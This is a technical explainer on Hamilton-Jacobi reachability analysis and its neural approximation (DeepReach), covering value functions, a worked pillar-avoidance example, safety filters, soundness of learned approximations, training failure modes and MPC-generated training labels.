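# Neural approximation of reachability value functions and the correction of their errors

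## The value function of a reachability problem

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a moving system can still avoid failure. A state is everything about the system that affects how it moves next; for a car, that might be position, heading, speed and turn rate. Some states are already failures, such as a car touching a wall. In others, the car hasn't hit the wall yet but is moving too fast for any steering or braking to prevent the crash. Reachability analysis finds the states where failure is unavoidable by computing a number for every state that measures how close the system will come to failure if it acts as well as it can.

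Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved the theorem that current practice relies on and tested the method on air traffic, where failure means two aircraft coming within five nautical miles of each other. On about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, it detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Their software stored the value function on a grid, and grids become impractical beyond about six state variables. For larger systems, researchers now train neural networks to approximate the value function, though these networks can classify a state as safe when failure from it is unavoidable. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, brought this approach to reachability problems with nine and ten state variables.

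### Dynamics, failure and margin

The system moves according to x' = f(x,u,d), where x is the state, a list of n numbers, and x' is its rate of change. The control u consists of the inputs we can choose, such as steering or thrust. The disturbance d represents effects outside our control, such as wind, another vehicle, or modeling error. Both u and d range over bounded sets, and the analysis assumes the worst disturbance within its bounds.

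The designer then specifies a failure set, the states that the system must never enter, and describes it by a margin function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly on that set. The margin is usually the signed distance to the set's boundary, positive outside the set and negative inside it. If there are several requirements, the margin is the smallest of their separate margins. For a model race car, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, take the minimum of the distance to the track edge and the room left before the car breaks its speed or turn-rate limits.

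The margin describes only the present state. The value function V(x,τ) extends it over the next τ seconds, where τ is the time-to-go, the time left until the horizon:

V(x,τ) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over controls, of the minimum of l(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ.

V is the smallest margin along the system's trajectory when the control tries to maximize that margin and the disturbance tries to minimize it. If V is positive, the system can stay out of the failure set for the whole τ seconds. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube (BRT), from which failure is unavoidable under the worst disturbance. The complement of the BRT is the safe set. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that this construction is useful because it turns the yes-or-no question of whether the system hits the obstacle into a question about a quantity,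 which calculus can handle.

V takes the minimum over time because a score based only on the final state could be good even for a trajectory that passed through an obstacle and came out the other side. Mitchell and colleagues ruled this out in their proof by letting the disturbance freeze the motion at any moment, so that a trajectory that enters the failure set can be held there.

The order of play also matters. The disturbance may respond to the control's present choice, but not to its future ones. Real wind doesn't respond to the control, but a gust could happen to be the worst possible one for that choice, and a safety guarantee has to cover that case. Mitchell and colleagues gave the disturbance this advantage deliberately, because overestimating the unsafe set is safer than underestimating it.

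*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that V ≤ 0 marks exactly the unsafe states only if the failure set includes its own boundary and the set of velocities available to the disturbance is convex, meaning that it contains every velocity between any two of its members. This requirement had gone unnoticed for two decades. In the paper's counterexample, the disturbance can push left or right at full strength but never at half strength, and V is zero at some starting states from which the controller can always avoid failure. The error affects only states where V is exactly zero, and in obstacle avoidance it is conservative, because a state with positive V is still safe.

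### The equation

Computing V from its definition would mean searching over every possible control signal from every state. Dynamic programming replaces that search with a condition on neighbouring states. Over a short time h, the smallest margin ahead is either the margin now or the smallest margin from wherever the system will be h seconds later:

V(x,τ) ≈ min{ l(x), max over u and min over d of V(x + h·f(x,u,d), τ − h) }.

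Expanding the last term for small h brings in the spatial gradient ∇V, the list of slopes of V along each state variable, and the Hamiltonian

H(x,p) = max over u and min over d of p·f(x,u,d),

which, with p = ∇V, is the rate at which V changes along the motion under best control and worst disturbance. In the limit V satisfies

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x,∇V), V − l } = 0, with V(x,0) = l(x).

The maximum of two terms is zero when neither is positive and at least one is zero. If V − l is zero, the current margin is the smallest the system will meet, and from here it can keep or increase that margin. If V is less than l, the smallest margin is still to come, and the other term must be zero, so ∂V/∂τ = H. This means that V stays constant as the system follows its best trajectory and the time-to-go decreases, because the closest approach that V records has not happened yet. The initial condition V(x,0)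 = l(x) applies when no time is left and the current margin is the only one to count.

Many papers, including Bansal and Tomlin's, use clock time t, which runs forward to a final time T. The same condition is then min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x). Substituting τ = T − t and changing the sign throughout turns one form into the other.

In a related problem, the system must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, formulate this as an optimal control problem of the same kind. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) extends this to goals and obstacles that move. In reach-avoid problems, the equation has an additional term, so that one function bounds V from above and another bounds it from below. The sign convention is also often reversed, so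 that negative values indicate success.

### A worked example: the pillar

A robot drifts towards a square pillar at unit speed and can move sideways at up to unit speed. Its state is its position (x,y), with dynamics x' = −1 and y' = u, where |u| ≤ 1. There is no disturbance. The pillar is centred at the origin and extends R in each direction, so the margin is l = max(|x|,|y|) − R.

Take a start in front of the pillar, with x ≥ |y|. The sensible plan is to move sideways at full speed, away from the centreline y = 0. After s seconds the forward distance has shrunk to x − s and the sideways distance has grown to |y| + s. The margin depends on the larger of the two, so it falls until they are equal, at s = (x − |y|)/2, and rises afterwards. Its lowest point is

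V = (x + |y|)/2 − R.

No other plan does better, because at that moment every plan has a forward distance of (x + |y|)/2 and a sideways distance of at most the same amount.

With R = 1, the start (1.5, 0) gives V = 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The robot starts half a unit clear of the pillar but cannot avoid hitting it, because even at full sideways speed it passes through (0.75, 0.75), which is inside the pillar. The start (2.5, 0) gives V = 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and the robot's closest approach is at (1.25, 1.25), a quarter of a unit clear. The BRT is therefore the pillar plus a triangle in front of it, with its tip at (2, 0).

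These values assume a horizon of at least (x − |y|)/2 seconds. With less time left, the robot does not reach its closest approach, and V = x − τ − R. From (1.5, 0) with τ = 0.4, this gives V = +0.1, which is correct because the collision happens only after 0.5 seconds. Beside and behind the pillar, the robot can keep the margin from falling, so V = l.

The formula for V satisfies the equation ∂V/∂τ = H, where H = −∂V/∂x + |∂V/∂y|. In front of the pillar and over a long horizon, V has slope 1/2 along x and plus or minus 1/2 along y, so H = −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, and V no longer changes with τ. Over a short horizon, V = x − τ − R, and both sides of the equation equal −1.

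### Kinks and the viscosity solution

The formula has a kink along the line y = 0. V rises with y at a rate of 1/2 just above the line and falls with y at the same rate just below it, so V has no derivative in y on the line. The kink occurs because passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good from the line, and the best choice flips as the robot crosses it. Such kinks are normal in reachability problems, even when the dynamics and the margin are smooth, and a smooth network can only round them off.

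The gradient does not exist at a kink, so the equation has no meaning there in the ordinary sense. Requiring the equation to hold only away from the kinks is too weak. The function (x − |y|)/2 − R, whose crease points up instead of down, also satisfies ∂V/∂τ = H on either side of the centreline, because H depends on the size of the sideways slope but not its sign. Yet it cannot be a value function, because a robot off the line could hold its value by steering inwards, but once on the line it would lose value whatever it did.

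The viscosity solution is the generalised solution that excludes such false solutions. Its definition replaces the missing gradient at a kink with the gradients of smooth functions that touch V there from above or below, and imposes one inequality on those from above and another on those from below. In the pillar example, the true crease satisfies these inequalities but the inverted one does not. Under standard conditions on the dynamics, the value function is the only viscosity solution. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the BRT is the set where this solution is zero or negative.

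### From the value function to a controller

The value function also induces a policy, which at each state picks the control that most increases V, the u that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian. In the pillar example, this control is full speed sideways, away from the centreline. On the centreline either direction works, but a robot that starts at (2.5, 0) and averages the two to u = 0 hits the pillar after a second and a half.

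The induced policy is designed only to avoid failure, so a robot with a job to do can't follow it all the time. A safety filter lets a task controller, such as a human driver or a learned racing policy, choose the actions as long as V is comfortably positive, and switches to the induced policy when V gets too low. For a safety filter, engineers usually choose a horizon long enough that V has stopped changing, which took five seconds in the race car problem of Wang and colleagues.

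Suppose the task controller in the pillar example drives straight ahead from (2.5, 0). V falls by half a unit per second and reaches zero at (2, 0). A filter that waits until V is zero and then steers at full speed will graze the corner of the pillar at (1, 1), which counts as failure because the margin there is zero, so it has to switch slightly earlier. Since V can drop by at most one unit per second in this problem, a filter that checks ten times a second is safe if it switches once V is 0.1 or less.

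In principle, this kind of switching interferes as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues note that it can make a robot chatter, switching rapidly and jerkily between two controllers, when the task keeps pushing it towards the boundary. A common alternative is to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the action closest to the proposed one that does not let V fall too fast. Both kinds of filter rely on V and usually on its gradient.

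### What a grid costs

Most systems have no closed formula for V, so the classical method is to compute it on a grid. The solver stores V at regularly spaced points, sets it to l at τ = 0, and advances τ in small steps, estimating slopes from neighbouring points and resetting V to l wherever V would exceed l. This works well on small problems. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, tested such a solver on a problem much like the pillar example, but with a round obstacle instead of a square one. On grids from 50 to 800 points a side, the largest error in the boundary of the BRT stayed below about a third of a grid cell.

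The difficulty is the number of points. With 101 points per axis and four bytes for each stored value, the cost grows as follows.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101³ ≈ 1.03 million | 4 megabytes |
| 6 | 101⁶ ≈ 1.06 trillion | 4.2 terabytes |
| 10 | 101¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 440 exabytes |

Computing time grows even faster because a stability condition ties the time step to the grid spacing. Halving the spacing in six dimensions requires 64 times as many points and twice as many time steps. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at six state variables, and a problem with two five-variable cars has ten. Grids near the limit have to be coarse. For a single five-variable car, Wang and colleagues used between 13 and 122 points per axis, about 159 million in total. Using 101 points on every axis would have required more than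 ten billion.

### Sound approximations

Any method that avoids the grid produces an approximation of V, which can mislabel states in two ways. Labeling a safe state unsafe makes the filter intervene too early, which reduces performance. The more dangerous error is a false safe label, where an unsafe state is labeled safe and the filter does not intervene until a crash is unavoidable. An approximation is sound if it produces no false safe labels.

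Soundness is different from accuracy. In the pillar example, an approximation that is 0.3 too low everywhere wrongly rejects (2.5, 0), giving it a value of −0.05, but is sound because it accepts no lost state. An approximation that is 0.3 too high everywhere has an error of the same size but is unsound, because it accepts the lost state (1.5, 0), giving it a value of +0.05. Being at or below the true V everywhere is enough for soundness but not necessary, since only the sign matters. Soundness alone is not worth much, because a function that is negative everywhere is sound but rejects every state, so the aim is a safe set that is both sound and large.

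Grid solvers are not sound in this strict sense either. Mitchell and colleagues designed theirs for accuracy and state that its error can have either sign. But a grid solver's error shrinks predictably with the grid spacing, so an engineer with a three-dimensional problem can refine the grid until the error is too small to matter.

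## Training a network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation: DeepReach

DeepReach stores V in the weights of a neural network instead of on a grid. The network takes a state x and a time-to-go τ and returns a number Vθ(x,τ), where θ stands for the weights. Bansal and Tomlin used three hidden layers of 512 units. Each extra state variable adds one input, which requires only 512 more weights.

Networks usually learn from examples with known answers, but nobody has the correct values for a nine-variable problem, so DeepReach trains on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation instead. The training program measures how far Vθ is from satisfying the equation and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Researchers call networks trained this way physics-informed neural networks.

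### The training loop

The amount by which Vθ fails the equation at a point is the residual,

r(x,τ) = max{ ∂Vθ/∂τ − H(x,∇Vθ), Vθ − l }.

One training iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 65,000 random states, spread uniformly over the region of interest, each with a time-to-go.
2. Compute Vθ at these points, along with its slopes in τ and in every state variable. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the network's layers, gives the slopes exactly and needs no neighbouring points.
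3. Insert the slopes into the Hamiltonian. In most mechanical systems the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, so the best choice lies at the edge of the allowed range and H has a formula. In the pillar example, H = −∂V/∂x + |∂V/∂y|.
4. Average the size of the residual over all the points and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

For the pillar with R = 1, the true value at the state (2.5, 0.5) is 0.5 when plenty of time is left, and its slope is 1/2 along each axis. If the network returns 0.6, with slopes of 0.5 along x and 0.3 along y and no change with τ, then H = −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the first term of the residual is 0.2. The second term is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. The residual is the larger of the two, 0.2, and comes entirely from the error in the slope along y. The value 0.6 is also wrong, but the residual would be the same if the network returned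 0.5 or −3 with the same slopes.

The equation alone therefore does not determine V. A network that returns −1 everywhere has no slopes, so H is zero, and it never exceeds the margin, whose lowest value is −1. Its residual is zero at every point, yet it labels every state unsafe. The condition V(x,0) = l(x) rules this function out, so Bansal and Tomlin added it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

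loss = average of |Vθ(x,0) − l(x)| + λ · average of |r(x,τ)|.

The weight λ balances the two terms and was chosen so that both started out about equal. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) used λ = 150 when training on the same three-variable benchmark.

The values are known in advance only at τ = 0, and the network has to learn those at larger τ by using the equation to extend them. Bansal and Tomlin therefore began with 10,000 iterations of pretraining at τ = 0 alone, with λ set to zero. Over the next 100,000 iterations, they steadily extended the range of τ from zero to the full horizon. This second phase, called the curriculum, processed about 6.5 billion points.

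The network and training procedure have changed little. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses a sine network of the same size, with 120,000 iterations of pretraining and 120,000 more afterwards. The range of times reaches the four-second horizon halfway through the second phase. This network takes the sine and cosine of the vehicle's angle instead of the angle itself, so its output is the same after a full turn.

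### Why sine activations help

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The most common one, ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat facets, so its slope is constant on each facet and jumps at the edges.

DeepReach uses the value function's slopes both in the residual during training and in the induced policy afterwards. If the slope along y has the wrong sign in the pillar example, the robot steers towards the centreline even when the value is accurate.

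Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues proposed the sine as an activation function in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020). The derivative of a sine is a cosine, which is a shifted sine, so the slopes of a sine network form another sine network and are as well behaved as the original. In one experiment, a sine network and a ReLU network with extra periodic inputs both learned to reproduce an image from its pixel values, but only the sine network also got the image's slopes right. They then trained a sine network on the slopes alone and recovered the image, apart from some variation in brightness. DeepReach faces a similar task, since it must recover a function mostly from conditions on its slopes.

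Sine networks need carefully chosen starting weights. Sitzmann and colleagues drew them from a range that keeps the signals similarly distributed from layer to layer, and scaled up the first layer by a factor of 30 so that it starts with several waves across the input range. Without careful initialization, accuracy and training speed were poor. A review, *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), therefore treats the activation and the starting weights as a single design.

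Bansal and Tomlin tested the choice of sine activation by replacing it with ReLU and two smooth S-shaped functions, tanh and sigmoid, and training each network from five random starts. All three alternatives had mean squared errors about ten times as large as with sine, and none found the correct solution.

### The original experiments

That comparison used Air3D, a standard small test of reachability methods. Two vehicles, a pursuer and an evader, move in a plane at 0.75 metres per second, and each can turn at up to 3 radians per second. The pursuer tries to come within 0.25 metres of the evader in the next second. The evader's turn rate is the control, and the pursuer's is the disturbance. Only the vehicles' relative position and heading matter, so there are three state variables. The surface of the BRT has sharp edges, but an almost exact formula for it makes errors easy to measure.

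After about 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the mean squared error against that formula was 1.9×10⁻⁴. The BRT volume error, the share of states on the wrong side of the boundary, was 0.43%. Training no longer typically takes this long. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) trained a smaller network on the residual for the same kind of game in just over a minute.

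| Problem | State variables | Pretraining iterations | Training time | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 3 | 10,000 | 16 hours | Almost exact formula; 101³ grid |
| Two vehicles | 6 | 10,000 | 17 hours | Air3D formula |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 60,000 | 20 hours | One slice, two simulated starts |
| Narrow passage | 10 | 60,000 | 25 hours | Simulated scenarios |

The two-vehicle problem is Air3D with each vehicle's position and heading as separate state variables. A grid would need about a million times as many points, but DeepReach's training time and error (2.1×10⁻⁴) barely changed. Bansal and Tomlin concluded that the computation needed depends on how complicated V is and not directly on the number of variables. The test makes that conclusion easier to reach, because V still depends on only three combinations of its six inputs.

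In the nine-variable game, one pursuer faces two evaders, and the evaders lose if any two of the three vehicles come within 0.25 metres of each other. Engineers had usually approximated the BRT by solving the game for each pair and merging the results. This misses the states from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide, because a turn that escapes the pursuer may lead into the other evader. The learned BRT included a region of such states. In simulation, the evaders collided when the pursuer started inside this region and narrowly escaped when it started just outside. But all three vehicles followed the learned function, so the collision shows only that the learned evasion fails from that start, and a different evasion might still succeed.

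The narrow passage is a reach-avoid problem with two cars, each described by its position, heading, speed and steering angle. One car has to pass a stranded vehicle by moving into the oncoming car's lane. The cars would collide if they followed their planned paths. When the learned controller took over at the boundary of the safe set, the oncoming car moved towards the kerb, the other turned more tightly around the stranded vehicle, and both reached their goals. Without retraining, the same network also handled a second scenario in which only the oncoming car gave way.

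Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. They regard this curse, the exponential growth of computation with the number of state variables, as a fundamental limit on any method based on dynamic programming. They take DeepReach's success with nine and ten variables to suggest that the value functions of many common robots have a simpler underlying structure. The three-vehicle game fits this explanation, since shifting or rotating the whole scene does not change V, which therefore depends on only six numbers. They also acknowledge that a trained network will always have some error, which makes safety guarantees difficult.

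### Building in the terminal condition

In the original loss, a network can be slightly wrong at τ = 0 if this lowers the residual elsewhere, and errors at τ = 0 spread to larger τ. Balancing the two terms also takes tuning and can destabilise training, as Wang and colleagues note. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the problem by writing

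Vθ(x,τ) = l(x) + τ · Nθ(x,τ),

where Nθ is the output of the network. At τ = 0 the second part vanishes, so Vθ equals the margin whatever the weights are, and the loss needs only the residual. The network now has to learn the average change in value per second of time-to-go. In the pillar example, the state (1.5, 0) has a margin of 0.5. The correct output there is −1 at τ = 0.4, where V = 0.1, and −0.375 at τ = 2, where V = −0.25.

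Pretraining also changes with this formula. The slope of Vθ in τ at τ = 0 is the network's output, so random starting weights produce random slopes. Singh and colleagues therefore first trained the output at τ = 0 towards zero. This mainly reduced the variation between runs and made little difference to the average result.

They compared the methods on four problems, with five random starts each. After training, they corrected every learned function with a sampling-based check and measured how much of the state space the check could still certify at a safety level of 99.99%.

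| Form of Vθ | Rimless wheel (2 variables) | Bicycle robot (5) | Rocket landing (6) | Three aircraft (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone (DeepReach) | 44.1% | 41.4% | 0.4% | 62.3% |
| l + network | 41.1% | 35.4% | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| l + τ · network | 51.4% | 61.1% | 33.4% | 68.6% |

Adding l without the factor τ did worse than DeepReach on three of the four problems, so the gain comes from meeting the condition exactly. The gain was largest for the rocket, whose landing zone is so small that slight errors at τ = 0 ruin the result. For the bicycle robot, which drives among five obstacles, DeepReach recovered 92% of the reference volume before the correction and the new form recovered 95%. Accuracy on average is not enough because the correction depends on the worst errors, and it removed much more volume from DeepReach's set than from the new form's.

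This form is now common, and *ConDR* (2026) calls it DeepReach. Park and Tu changed it to Vθ = l − τ·ρ(Nθ), where ρ is a nonnegative function such as the square. This also guarantees Vθ ≤ l, which the true value function always satisfies. With ordinary residual training on a 13-variable quadrotor, using the square raised the share of states kept safe by the induced policy from 85% to 89%. But another choice of ρ lowered that share from 46% to 26% on a two-variable drone, and no choice was best in every case.

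### Later tests of activation functions

Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, tested whether ReLU layers, which are easier to train, could replace some of the sine layers in the three-vehicle game. For each network, they ran 100,000 rollouts (trajectories simulated under a given policy) and counted how often the outcome contradicted the network's label in either direction. The error rate was 19.0% with sine in every layer, 23.5% with ReLU in every layer, and 19% to 28% for mixed networks, with the first and last layers mattering most. Wang and Wu give one figure per design, so differences of a point or less mean little. The overall error level is more informative, since even their best network, which had an extra sine layer, mislabelled 18.4% of the states. The 2020 experiments had judged the same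 game by one slice and two simulations.

Activations other than sine can also work. Park and Tu used swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU. In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) succeeded with tanh, which had failed in the 2020 comparison. Their networks meet the terminal condition exactly and have shortcut connections between layers, so the effect of an activation function seems to depend on the rest of the design.

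Sine networks can also be inaccurate where the safety boundary has sharp corners. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports that a sine network trained on a quadrotor that has to fly through a gate produced strong ripples and did not match the true value function near the gate.

### Systems without a formula for the best control

In all the original experiments, H had a formula. Some systems have no such formula, such as a drone flying in wind with drag that grows with the square of its airspeed. The training program must then search for the best control u and the worst disturbance d at every point in every iteration. Li and colleagues do this by repeatedly moving u in the direction that raises p·f and d in the direction that lowers it, returning each to its allowed range after every step.

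Li and colleagues proved that training can treat the best u and the worst d as constants when it updates the weights. Changing the weights changes the gradient p, which in turn changes u and d, but training can ignore this effect. This avoids the extra time and memory needed to follow it back through every step of the search.

A small example shows why. Suppose a vehicle gains distance at rate u and uses energy at rate u²/2, and V has slope p along distance and 1 along energy. Then H is the maximum of pu − u²/2 over u. The best u is p, so H = p²/2, and its derivative with respect to p is p. If we hold u fixed at its best value and differentiate pu − u²/2 with respect to p, we get u, which is also p. The two derivatives agree because, at the maximum, a small change in u has no first-order effect on pu − u²/2. The proof also covers controls at the limit of their range. It assumes that the best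 pair of u and d is unique and that the order in which the two sides choose does not matter.

The search does not need to be very precise either. In a ten-variable test, the search converged at 22% of the points with a fixed step size and at 99% with an adaptive one, but the final losses differed by only about 3%.

Li and colleagues then modified the six-variable two-vehicle game so that the evader slows down when it turns hard. The learned BRT closely matched a grid solution in relative coordinates and was slightly conservative. Slowing down let the evader escape from some positions where it would otherwise have lost.

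Their largest problem has 50 variables and consists of 25 separate pursuit games. The evaders lose overall if they lose any one game. In rollouts, 96.4% of the states labelled safe stayed safe, and 85.4% of those labelled unsafe failed. The games do not interact, so V is the smallest of 25 two-variable value functions, and the problem is easier than its size suggests. A six-variable quadrotor problem with wind was harder. The network predicted that the quadrotor would reach its target from 922 starting states, but from 85 of them the quadrotor crashed or ran out of time. In 51 of those cases, Vθ was within 0.05 of zero.

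### How training fails

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, attribute much of DeepReach's trouble to the weak signal from the residual. At many points, such as (2.5, 0.5) in the pillar example, the residual depends only on the slopes of Vθ, so nothing directly corrects a wrong value there. Where Vθ − l is the larger term, the update does not depend on the slopes.

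They also found that a network can reach a low loss while Vθ is far from the true value function. The pillar example shows how this can happen even when the terminal condition holds exactly. Suppose Vθ starts at l, falls linearly to −1 over the first 0.02 seconds of time-to-go, and stays there for the rest of a two-second horizon. After the fall, the residual is zero, as it was for the constant function. During the fall, ∂Vθ/∂τ is very negative, but the maximum is the other term, Vθ − l, which is moderate. Over a square six units wide centred on the pillar, the average residual is only about 0.01, although the function labels every state unsafe.

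The curriculum makes this failure less likely. When the time range has grown to only 0.02 seconds, this function's average residual is about 1, so the loss penalizes it heavily.

Averages can also hide large errors in small regions. Hofgard took trained Air3D networks and continued training them to minimize the largest residual instead of the average. This reduced the largest error in the value function and brought the BRT closer to the correct one.

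Results can vary widely between runs, even on small problems. On the two-variable drone, Park and Tu's basic version of residual training had an average relative error of 0.35 over three random starts, with a standard deviation of 0.44. On a 40-variable problem, about 39% of the states were safe under the induced policy, but the network labelled none of them safe. Its relative error was 1.77, while a function equal to zero everywhere would have an error of 1. This version met the terminal condition exactly but used neither sine activations nor a curriculum, so these results do not show how the full DeepReach method would have performed.

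Reach-avoid problems are harder still because their equation nests a minimum and a maximum. This makes the loss less smooth, as *From Space to Time* (2025) points out, and leaves the network with almost no signal over much of the state space. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified DeepReach on spacecraft docking, where the spacecraft has to pass close to the target without hitting it. With six state variables, the network identified 11% of the states from which a grid solver found docking possible, and its controller docked in 4.4% of simulations. With 13 variables, the controller docked in none of the simulations.

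A second cause, according to Thorup and colleagues, is that the usual curriculum moves on to longer horizons even if the network is still inaccurate at shorter ones, so early errors build up. They lengthen the horizon only after the network passes a test at the current one. Like Feng and colleagues, they also train on approximate values from simulated trajectories, which correct Vθ directly.

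## Adding trajectory data from predictive control

One remedy for the weak signal from the residual is to also train the network on labels, each an estimate of V at one state and time-to-go. Labels correct the values of Vθ where they are available, and the residual links the values at points in between to them.

### Earlier networks

Neural networks for reachability are older than DeepReach. *Neural approximation of PDE solutions* (Djeridane and Lygeros, 2006) and *A neural approximation to continuous time reachability computations* (Niarchos and Lygeros, 2006), both presented at a control conference in December 2006, used neural networks to approximate the value function. Neither method guaranteed that its errors would be on the cautious side. In their 2017 overview, Bansal and colleagues reported that early networks of this kind used less memory than grids on systems with two and three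 state variables. It was still unclear how well they would scale.

Jiang, Chou and colleagues (2016), in *Using Neural Networks to Compute Approximate and Guaranteed Feasible Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDE Solutions*, got their data from simulation. The task was to drive a car to a target as quickly as possible, and they trained a network to predict controls that would take the car from a given state to the target. Early in training, the predicted controls often led somewhere else. The simulation was still useful, because it showed which state those controls did connect to the target and how long the trip took. The fastest route can't take longer than one the car has already driven in simulation, so the recorded times were never below the true minimum. The estimate was close to the optimum from one starting state (10.23 seconds, against 10.00) but much too long from another (26.51 seconds, against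 14.84).

Generating the data and computing a controller took about five minutes on a 2012 laptop, while a grid solver needed four days on a desktop computer. This comparison overstates the network's advantage because its data covered only a corridor between one starting point and the target, and the problem had no disturbance.

Bansal and Tomlin also cite a classification method by Rubies-Royo and co-authors, which learns the control and disturbance policies instead of the value function. When the best control always lies at one end of its range, choosing it is a classification problem. In the pillar example, a classifier would only have to sort states into "steer left" and "steer right". Simulating the system under the learned policies then gives an estimate of V at any state.

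### Why labels are expensive

Finding V at a single state means finding the best control signal from that state over the whole horizon. Suppose a robot can steer fully left or fully right and can switch every 0.02 seconds. One second contains 50 decisions, so there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible sequences. A second such control input squares that number. Methods that improve a single sequence step by step need much less computation than checking every sequence, but they can get stuck on a plan that passes an obstacle on the wrong side.

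The search also has to start again for each state, and covering a high-dimensional state space takes many states. If there is a disturbance, the search must also find a response to each possible disturbance. DeepReach avoids these searches by training on the equation alone.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal kept the equation and added imperfect labels that take little compute to produce. Their method, MPC-guided DeepReach, gets these labels from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller simulates possible plans over a limited horizon, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again. Running MPC on a robot is slow because it has to search at every step. MPC-guided DeepReach searches only during training, and the robot later needs just the slopes of the network.

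### How a rollout becomes a label

To label a state, the training program

1. starts from a nominal control sequence, such as all zeros;
2. adds random noise to it to create many candidate sequences, and simulates a rollout for each;
3. records the smallest margin along each rollout and makes the best sequence the new nominal one;
4. repeats this for several rounds and stores the smallest margin of the best rollout as the label.

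*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to games with an adversary. It used 10 rounds of 100 sequences, or about a thousand rollouts per label, with time steps of 0.02 seconds.

In the pillar example with R = 1, a start at (2.5, 0) and a two-second horizon, V = 0.25. Suppose the candidates steer sideways at constant speeds of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. At speed 0 the robot drives into the pillar, and its smallest margin is −0.5. At 0.6 it clips the pillar with a margin of −0.06, and at 0.8 it passes with a margin of 0.11. The label after this round is 0.11. The next round samples speeds around 0.8 and may find one closer to the best speed of 1.

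Teoh and colleagues update the nominal sequence using only the best rollout. A widely used alternative, model predictive path integral control, averages the rollouts, giving better ones more weight. When the robot is in front of the pillar, averaging a good path on the left with a good path on the right could send it straight at the pillar.

A rollout also provides labels for the later states it passes through. After one second at sideways speed 0.8, the robot is at (1.5, 0.8) with one second left, and the smallest margin over the rest of the rollout is 0.11. This is a valid label for that state, and it is closer to the true value, 0.15, than the starting state's label was to its own. By storing such intermediate states, Feng and colleagues get many labels from each search with almost no extra computation.

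### Which way the labels err

Without a disturbance, V is the best result that any control signal can achieve. A rollout shows what one control signal achieves, so its label can't be higher than V. If the search is poor, the label is too low, as it was for all three candidates above. A positive label comes with a trajectory that proves the state safe, but a negative label may result from a failed search even when the state is safe.

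This argument does not account for the time steps. A simulation that checks the margin only at intervals can miss the closest approach. With half-second steps, the best plan from (2.5, 0) passes through (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), so the label is 0.5 instead of 0.25. With 0.02-second steps, the label is at most 0.01 too high, because the margin in this problem changes by at most one unit per second and no moment is more than 0.01 seconds from a check. In systems with curved trajectories, the simulation's integration error can add to this.

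A larger exception arises when the program refreshes its labels. Searching over a long horizon is difficult, so Feng and colleagues later simulate only a short stretch and use the network's own value at the end of it as the terminal cost. The label is then the smaller of the minimum margin along the stretch and Vθ at its last state. This shortens the search, and the labels improve as the network does, which helps training recover from bad plans found early. But the network's errors can also enter the labels. For example, the state (1.5, 0) is lost, with V = −0.25. After 0.2 seconds of full sideways motion, the robot is at (1.3, 0.2) with a margin of 0.3. If the network wrongly returns +0.1 there, the new label for (1.5, 0) is +0.1, which marks the lost state as safe. The labels remain lower bounds on the true value only if the rollouts cover the full remaining time.

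Even labels that never exceed V would not guarantee that the network is sound. The network fits them only approximately, and its output can still rise above V between labelled states.

### Training on both signals

Park and Tu describe three training phases. The network first learns from the rollout labels alone, which gives it roughly the right values before training uses the equation. In the second phase, the curriculum extends the time range as in DeepReach, and the loss combines the equation's residual with the distance between Vθ and the labels. The program periodically rebuilds the labels from the latest version of the network. The final phase, fine-tuning, reduces the number of false safe labels.

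The gradient of each part of the loss gives the change in the network's weights that would reduce that part fastest, and the part with the longer gradient has more influence on training. If the gradient for the labels is ten times as long as the one for the residual, the network will fit the errors in the labels, and the equation will have little effect. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the weighting of the two parts during training according to the lengths of their gradients.

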